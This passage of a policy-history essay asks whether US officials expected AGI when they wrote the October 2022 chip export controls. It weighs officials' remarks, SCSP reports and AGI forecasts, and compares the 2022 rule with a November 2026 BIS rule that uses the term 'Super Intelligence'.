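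Chhabra's remark is the best evidence from the time that an official close to the policy was thinking about large language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. ChatGPT runs on one, but in September 2022 few people outside the field had used one. The remark is only a few words long, and Chhabra didn't say what he feared the models would do. A government could have worried in 2022 that they might write propaganda or sort intercepted messages, without expecting transformative AI.

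At her briefing on 13 October, Kendler made broader claims about AI than any other official who explained the rule that autumn. She took them from the 2021 commission, which had called AI technologies "the most powerful tools in generations" for expanding knowledge and prosperity. She also quoted its view that a machine able to "perceive, evaluate, and act more quickly and accurately than a human" gives its owner an advantage in any field.

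The commission's point in that last sentence was that every field has some use for machines that outperform people at a particular task. That doesn't require one machine that can do everything, although the sentence sounds like a description of AGI when read alone. Spam filters already judge more messages per second than any person can, and chess programs have beaten every human player for years.

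Kendler listed much the same government concerns as the rule: military decisions, electronic warfare, radar, intelligence and facial recognition. She added the use of AI to create and spread disinformation, which BIS had left out of its written reasons. When asked what definition of AI BIS had used, she replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence".

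Estevez, the head of BIS, said less about AI than either of them. At the CNAS event on 27 October, he described the rule as restricting the best chips for AI and supercomputers, then talked mostly about sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons. He mentioned AI that China was "already using to suppress their own population". Audience members asked whether BIS might next control other technologies, including quantum computing, biotechnology and AI algorithms. He said he was paying attention to all of them and would bet on some action. He made no prediction about what AI would become.

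He spoke again on 7 December, a week after ChatGPT appeared. CSET's notice of the event, *Discussion with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez*, describes it as a talk about how BIS was responding to changes in geopolitics and technology. The notice does not report any view of his on AI's future.

### What people around the policy expected

Sullivan gave his speech at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and began by congratulating its staff on their new report. SCSP was the privately funded successor to the 2021 commission, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired both. SCSP had no statutory mandate, so it was free to write about AGI.

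SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022) twice comes close to discussing transformative AI. In the introduction, SCSP wrote that AI "could represent the next chapter of the industrial revolution", which is nearly the definition of the term. In the preface, it said that new technologies were starting "the most important century of all time for humanity". It took that phrase from Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had argued in 2021 that AI able to automate scientific research might arrive this century and transform the world. SCSP did not repeat his argument, and it applied the phrase to a whole "constellation" of technologies.

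The report's technology chapter, SCSP's *The Technologies That Will Drive Future American Competitiveness*, treats AI as one of five general-purpose technologies, along with computing, networks, biotechnology and energy. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads throughout the economy, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible. SCSP put AI at the centre of the five because AI was already helping researchers find drugs and new materials and control the hot gas inside experimental fusion reactors.

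SCSP also took language models seriously. Its staff asked three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and a model from Anthropic, about American competitiveness and printed the answers they liked best. They also printed a failure by Anthropic's model, which was trained on data ending in 2021 and rated a Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as unlikely. SCSP expected such models to improve "at an accelerating rate" and governments to use them for military and economic advantage.

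Even so, the chapter does not discuss AGI. SCSP suggested a national goal of supplying fusion power to the electricity grid by 2028, but its suggested goal for AI was a system that could explain its decisions to users. It called 2025–2030 the critical period in the contest with China because of China's military plans and ageing population, the race to build dominant technology platforms, and the American political calendar.

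By January 2025 SCSP had devoted an entire document to AGI, its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, which proposed a set of "moonshot" programmes, partly to acquire AGI systems for the government. So SCSP was willing to raise the subject with officials once it thought the time was right. That makes its silence about AGI in the 2022 chapter more informative than BIS's silence in the rule.

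The 2021 commission had also thought AI enormously important. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that Americans had not yet grappled with how profoundly the AI "revolution" would affect their economy, security and welfare. Yet the commission recommended a lead of only two generations in chips, so people who believed in an AI revolution could evidently still favour the kind of limited lead that Sullivan rejected.

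Most professional forecasters of AGI put it well beyond Sullivan's decade. In the summer of 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 700 machine-learning researchers. Their combined answers implied an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by around 2060. That August, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy known for a detailed model of when transformative AI might arrive, moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

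An official who expected AGI by 2032 would therefore have expected it sooner than most experts did, though others shared that view. There may have been such an official, but a general remark about AI's importance does not show that the speaker expected AGI by then, because in 2022 most people who made such remarks did not mean AGI.

### Would any argument fail without it?

Most of the government's arguments would be just as strong if AI had stopped improving in October 2022. Simulating a warhead or a missile doesn't require AI. The software for jamming radar, predicting engine failures and recognising faces already existed in some form. The argument for the controls on factories depended on these claims, so it didn't need a separate forecast about AI.

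Those arguments have gaps, but expecting transformative AI wouldn't fill them. For example, BIS offered almost no evidence that faster computers had given China better nuclear weapons, and a forecast about AI in 2035 wouldn't be evidence of that.

Sullivan's argument for the largest possible lead is different, because he never said why each addition to the lead would be worth the drawbacks. Transformative AI could be the reason, since a small lead in computing power might then grow into an overwhelming one. But fear of another rapid Chinese catch-up in chip-making could also be part of the reason, and Sullivan could have had that fear even if he thought AGI was science fiction.

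Whether the controls were worth their cost may depend on the chance of transformative AI. Suppose they cost the United States and its allies 10 units, keeping the chips from China's present military uses is worth 6, and holding China back would be worth another 100 if transformative AI arrived. The controls would then lose 4 units if there were no chance of transformative AI, but would be worth having if the chance were above 4 percent.

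These numbers are invented, but they show how an official could think transformative AI very unlikely and still support the controls because it was possible. BIS gave no estimate of the military benefit in its reasons for the rule, and Estevez told the CNAS audience that he did not balance trade against national security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials thought the ordinary military benefits were enough to justify the controls. If those benefits were as small as some of the public evidence suggests, people who defend the controls today may have to rely on the possibility of transformative AI more than officials admitted in 2022.

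### Does the design require it?

In an October 2022 analysis for CSIS, Gregory Allen inferred from the rule's design that the administration "believes the hype about the transformative potential of AI". He reasoned that the chip limits affected only a small part of the market at first, but that the administration intended to hold them constant while the rest of the world moved ahead.

He was right about the intention. When Paul Scharre asked Estevez at the CNAS event whether the limits would rise as chips improved, Estevez answered, "We stand a floor, expect to be standing on that floor."

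But Sullivan's goal also calls for fixed limits, whatever AI turns out to do. Allen was also writing about AI's importance for national security, and someone can expect AI to transform warfare without expecting another industrial revolution. His conclusion is reasonable if "transformative" means very important, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger meaning.

The requirement for fast links, the reach across all of China and the controls on factories all have explanations that don't involve AGI either.

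If officials had thought AGI was only three or four years away, they would probably have designed a different rule, with limits well below the A100's level from the start. They would probably also have worried about the renting of chips abroad, which BIS did not restrict, and about spies stealing finished models from American companies. In 2025, Estevez described the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a concern behind the worldwide framework for AI chips that BIS issued that January. BIS did not mention this concern in its reasons for the 2022 rule.

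The design fits better with the belief that AGI might arrive in 2035 or 2040, because controls on factories take years to have their full effect and a fixed limit is most restrictive towards the end of such a period. But the design would also fit a concern about China's ordinary weapons in 2035, so it doesn't show which of the two officials had in mind.

### What officials said later

CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* is the transcript of an event in January 2025 at which Allen interviewed Estevez, days before Estevez left office. Estevez said that the controls on chips and chip-making equipment since October 2022 had "all been about impeding" China's ability to build threatening large language models. When Allen asked him to compare the successive rules, he said they shared a focus on the national security risks of AI.

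If that is how he saw things in 2022, he did not say so at CNAS, where he talked about radar and missile seekers. "All" is also hard to reconcile with the rule, which restricted machines for simulating warheads and factories making storage chips for phones. By January 2025 he had overseen several more rules, and he had released the worldwide framework for AI chips the day before. It would be natural for him to remember the first rule as the start of an effort whose direction became clear to him only later.

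His account of the rule's origins supports that suspicion. He recalled that BIS issued it before "the explosion of ChatGPT", which was when people realised that AI was "a real thing" and not "woo-woo". He also said almost nobody on his staff had ever made a semiconductor. BIS corrected the chip limits in 2023, after he talked to chip designers and to companies building large models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency acting on a forecast of AGI would have had good reason to consult those companies thoroughly before writing the first version.

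Estevez probably exaggerated a real concern in hindsight. Chhabra had named language models before BIS released the rule, so at least one senior official was already thinking about them.

Even if his recollection is accurate, it doesn't show that officials expected AGI. He warned that the next generation of models would help with cyberwarfare and biological weapons, and that AI already improved targeting, logistics and command. A model could do all of that and still be far from doing the full range of human intellectual work.

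Sullivan discussed AGI in an interview on the Tech Stuff podcast, *Are the US and China in a Tech War?* (June 2025). The interviewer described a conversation in which Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, reportedly said the administration believed AGI would come within four years. Sullivan qualified this, saying the administration had treated it as "a distinct possibility" and planned for it, without being certain. He said his own view had "always been I'm not sure".

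Neither man was talking about October 2022. The four years ran from about the end of Biden's term, by which time language models had improved enormously. Sullivan gave a different reason for the chip controls when he discussed their origin. He said China had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2030 and had made chips a national priority, and the administration did not want to make that easier. He also recalled that in 2021 many people thought the United States would lose to China in AI. That concern would be a reason to want to stay ahead in any very important technology.

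Sullivan's approach to uncertainty is more relevant to 2022 than his forecast. He said his job was to look at the range of expert opinion and ask whether AGI within four years was credible enough to prepare for. If he reasoned this way in 2022, he could have seen the controls partly as insurance against AGI, much as in the example with invented numbers, though he didn't say he saw them that way.

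### Three ways to read the role of AI

On the most literal reading, AI mattered to the controls as ordinary military technology. It made radar more accurate and sped up staff work, and the United States did not want to supply it to a rival's armed forces. BIS said this in its written reasons, and Estevez said it in October 2022. But this reading doesn't explain why Sullivan spoke of scientific discovery and economic growth before military modernization, or why Kendler chose quotations about knowledge and prosperity to explain a security rule.

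Those remarks make more sense if officials saw AI as a general-purpose technology that the United States had to lead. AI could be that important without matching human intelligence. Electricity changed factories, homes and armies, and a country that fell behind in it would have suffered in all three. SCSP described AI in these terms, the 2021 commission had said something similar, and Sullivan's 2025 account is consistent with this view. The main objection is that officials denied having economic aims. Estevez said the controls were not about the "economic destruction of China". But officials could want to lead in a technology without wanting to ruin a competitor, and the statute gave them a reason to say as little as possible about economics.

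Others see the controls as an attempt to keep China from reaching AGI first. This would explain why BIS restricted the chips best suited to training large models before most politicians had heard of such models. It also fits Chhabra's remark and Estevez's later recollection. Supporters of this reading can say that nobody mentioned AGI because the term had no legal use and an official who talked about it in 2022 might have sounded eccentric. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence that AGI was the motive. Neither Sullivan nor Estevez mentions AGI in his account of the October 2022 rule.

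Different officials may have had different reasons, and one person could have had all three. The evidence best fits the view that officials saw AI as a general-purpose technology, and that BIS had a legal reason to discuss its military uses in particular. Some officials probably considered AGI possible, and a few may have thought it likely. A memo from before October 2022 that gave AGI as a reason for the controls would change this assessment considerably.

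### "Super Intelligence" in the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule released on 15 November 2026, calls the chips that train AI "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, so a reader who compares this rule with the October 2022 one could easily conclude that the government has since come to expect AGI and more.

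BIS explains in a footnote that it uses the term "Super Intelligence" because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, substituted it for "artificial intelligence". The new term covers everything the old one did, including software that recommends products to online shoppers, which BIS mentions in order to exempt it. BIS kept the old term in the name of the "AI Diffusion Rule", the Biden administration's worldwide framework, which the new rule formally rescinds. Writing "SI" in place of "AI" isn't a forecast, although the order's title sounds like one.

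The rule closes the gap that BIS left in 2022, which allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain reporting requirements.

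BIS gave examples of how advanced AI could threaten the United States, and they differ from its list in 2022:

| Harm | October 2022 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Better calculations in design and testing | More effective weapons, developed with advanced AI |
| Conventional weapons | Missiles, radar, jamming and autonomous systems | More effective advanced weapons |
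| Military decisions, planning and logistics | Named | Covered only by a general phrase about military activities |
| Surveillance of China's own citizens | Named | Not among the examples |
| Cyber-espionage and disruption | Not named | Named |
| Theft of algorithms | Not named | Named |
| Disinformation | Not named, though Kendler mentioned it six days later | Named |

In 2022 BIS worried about what China could calculate with powerful computers, and its written reasons never mentioned training an AI model. By 2026 its concerns gave AI a much larger role than improving radar. It wanted to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train and run advanced models, because those models could help develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

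The harms the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named in 2026 are all things people might do with a capable tool, so this still isn't a claim about AGI. BIS did not argue that AI would replace human researchers, transform the economy or escape human control. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It justifies the rule by citing the growth of cloud computing and the need to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

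Even after the president had proclaimed an era of super intelligence, the government defended a chip control by listing weapons, spying and sabotage. The fact that the October 2022 rule does not mention AGI is therefore even weaker evidence of what officials expected then.
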